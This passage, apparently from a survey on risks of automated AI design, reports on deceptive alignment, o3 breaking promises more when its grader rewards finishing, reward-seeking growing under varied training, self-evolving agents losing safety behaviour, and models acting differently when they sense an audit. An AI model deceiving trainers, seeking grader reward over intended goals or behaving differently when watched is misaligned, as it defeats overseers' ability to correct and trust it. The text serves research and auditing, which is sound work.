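4. On new tasks, the goals can come apart while the planning still works. The model then pursues the wrong goal competently.

The most worrying version is deceptive alignment. A model with the wrong goal might detect that it is in training and that bad behaviour would lead to changes in its goal. Behaving well until training ended would then protect that goal. This requires a model whose goal extends past the end of training and which has a good internal representation of how training works.

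Critics have disputed several steps. Turner (2022), in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, so an agent can learn to do rewarding things without having a concept of reward. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, dispute the claim that deception is likely because many possible goals would lead to it. By the same reasoning, neural networks should nearly always overfit, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. In practice, networks often generalise well.

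Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises a different objection. A model that aims directly for whatever training favours doesn't need the extra reasoning of a deceptive model, which has to work out that a high score serves some further goal. Seeking reward is one of several such aims, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that training will produce any of them.

The coin agent shows that the basic failure occurs, at least in small systems. It doesn't show planning or deception, since a simple habit of running to the right would explain what it did. Evidence for deceptive alignment would have to come from models that know much more about their own training.

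### Testing whether a model sides with its grader

Højmark and colleagues provide some of that evidence. They study reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the team made the two conflict:

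1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader wants one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The test works only if the documents describe authorities whose preferences conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one authority's preference, and the test failed. For example, a model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents saying that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it adopted the style too.

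The researchers applied the test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can finish the job only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
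|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents. It still broke it about as often after learning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but almost never after learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

The researchers also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the model sided with the grader over the other authorities more as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so it is less likely that later versions were simply more responsive to the documents in general.

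As a further check, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority each time. The team also tested a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Its average shift in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

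This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but the effect may not always occur. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The models and their training differ, so both results could be right.

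The test needs access to the model's parameters, and it covers only the kinds of task that the researchers try. The documents might also favour one authority in some way that nobody noticed. The researchers changed the model's beliefs through training to make the test harder for it to recognise, but they can't be sure that it never did.

No meta-learner designed o3's training, which was an ordinary inner loop under a fixed procedure. The result still matters for machine-made designs because many searches use language models to write or grade candidates. A harness can also direct a model's attention to the grader. AIDE₈₅'s reminder about private data is probably harmless, but it shows how a search can find a strategy that takes the grader into account.

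### Why more variety may not help

More varied tasks would have fixed the coin agent. If the coin had appeared in different places during training, running right would have stopped earning rewards. Reward-seeking is harder to remove by varying the tasks. A competent reward-seeker earns as much as a model with the intended goal when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so training does not favour either one. The reward-seeker earns more if the grader makes a mistake.

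Variety might even make the problem worse. The blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of any strategy that raises the score. Against the model's ordinary behaviour, a trick that works on only one task starts with odds of 1 to 100, and reward-seeking starts with odds of 1 to 10,000. After 20 rounds on that single task, both odds have grown about a million-fold, to roughly 10,000 to 1 for the trick and 100 to 1 for reward-seeking, so the trick is by far the most likely strategy.

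If the 20 rounds are spread evenly over ten tasks, each with its own trick, each trick gets only two rounds, which takes its odds to 4 to 100. Reward-seeking works on all ten tasks. If everything the model learns about it on one task carries over to the others, it still gets all 20 doublings and reaches odds of about 100 to 1. It then dominates, even though it started out much rarer than the tricks and was no more useful on any single task.

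The toy model in *Physics of RL* is more detailed, allowing for partial transfer between tasks and for strategies that improve with practice. In its simulations, even a very rare tendency to seek reward can come to dominate if the environments are varied enough. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as competing skills. The model also assumes that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker do it, an assumption its author considers unrealistic.

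One reader of *Physics of RL* suggested that its theoretical model should include how hard each strategy is to learn. If reward-seeking only works on top of the skills that a task needs anyway, a model in training might do better to keep improving those skills. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic works across many environments too, and it has nothing to do with seeking reward.

The arithmetic example matters most for anyone choosing discovery tasks. Varied tasks favour general strategies of every kind, including solving the tasks as intended, so the evidence that they improve results on held-out tasks still stands. But if a grader has the same blind spot on every task, a design that exploits it may look unusually general. Adding tasks is safer when the new ones have different, independently written graders, so that no single exploit works on all of them. Nobody seems to have tested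 whether the hypothesis about reinforcement learning also holds for searches over harnesses or update rules.

Measurements could help settle such arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The team checked it on different models and training setups.

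A simple equation may also let people predict, before training, whether a misbehaviour will become more common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict a behaviour's growth from two measurements: how common it is before reinforcement learning, and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. With one constant fitted on a single run, the equivalent equation for rewards predicted gains across 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Teams could use this equation to compare graders before an expensive run, but only for misbehaviours they already know how to measure.

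### Harm that nobody scored

A coding benchmark gives an agent points for passing tests, but usually none for refusing a dangerous request or keeping a password secret. A search for higher-scoring agents can therefore produce one that no longer does these things, and the results won't show it.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change themselves as they work. They found that an agent's safety behaviour could get worse as it accumulated memories of earlier tasks. Agents also introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused tools. The problems were widespread and affected agents based on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. These risks don't depend on full self-improvement, because an agent can change its memory and tools without changing the procedure that improves it.

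An agent's memory can raise its score while causing harm, even if the language model's parameters don't change. For example, a customer-service agent might record that customers give high ratings after a refund. The note is accurate, but relying on it may lead the agent to give refunds to customers who aren't owed them. If the ratings are the score, the agent seems to be improving.

Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out safety, a self-improving system could make safety problems worse with each generation. They found no harmful behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, which ran in isolated environments with time limits. Zhang and colleagues also suggest adding safety to the score. That would help with the safety properties people include, but the search could find ways to game that part of the score too.

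Auditors can check for this kind of harm by testing behaviour that played no part in the search. They should give the starting design and the final one the same tests, because the language model may have had a problem before the search began. For an agent, the tests could include harmful requests, attempts to extract private data, and a security review of every tool it has made. Auditors should test agents with memory both at the start and after a long period of use.

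Audits easily miss rare harm. If an agent does something dangerous in 1% of tasks, an audit of 50 tasks will miss it about 60% of the time. Auditors would need to check about 300 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Auditors also miss harm they didn't think to look for.

A capable model may also behave differently during an audit. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Auditors can make their tests more realistic or examine records of ordinary use, but an audit that finds no problems is weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being audited.

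### Designs that are hard to understand

A design's failures are easier to predict when people understand how it works. A long search tends to make a design harder to understand, because each accepted change builds on earlier ones. Srikanth and colleagues describe the agents that AIDE² discovered as complex and hard to interpret. They don't know which parts drive the performance and which are useless leftovers from earlier steps. This also makes the agents harder to use in a product, where the code has to work with existing features and infrastructure.

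Researchers can find out which components matter by removing them one at a time, rerunning the tests and seeing whether the score falls. In AIDE₈₅, this would show that the rule against lucky winners is useless. They can also rerun the audits after each removal to find which component causes an unwanted behaviour, which the score alone would not reveal.

Removing components one at a time can miss those that back each other up. Suppose an agent has two safeguards against the same error, and scores 80 with either or both but 70 with neither. Removing either one alone doesn't change the score, so both seem useless, but removing both lowers it by ten points. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 components have over a million combinations. Random variation between runs can also hide small effects.

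Reading the accepted changes is the most direct check, and it is often manageable. AIDE² accepted only seven in its main run. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records each agent's ancestry, so people can trace a suspicious score back to the change that produced it. Changes that affect logging, tests, scoring or permissions are worth reading first, even if they seem helpful. AIDE₈₅'s repair of a broken scoring script was a real improvement, but a harmful change to the same script could have looked similar.

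Reading the code works less well when the important behaviour isn't in it. The effect of a new line in a prompt depends on the language model, and may change when someone swaps the model. Learned networks such as VeLO and DiscoRL's meta-network are even harder to read because they consist of numbers. Researchers can sometimes replace such a network with a formula, as they did when they turned LPO into DPO, but the formula explains the network only as far as the two behave alike.
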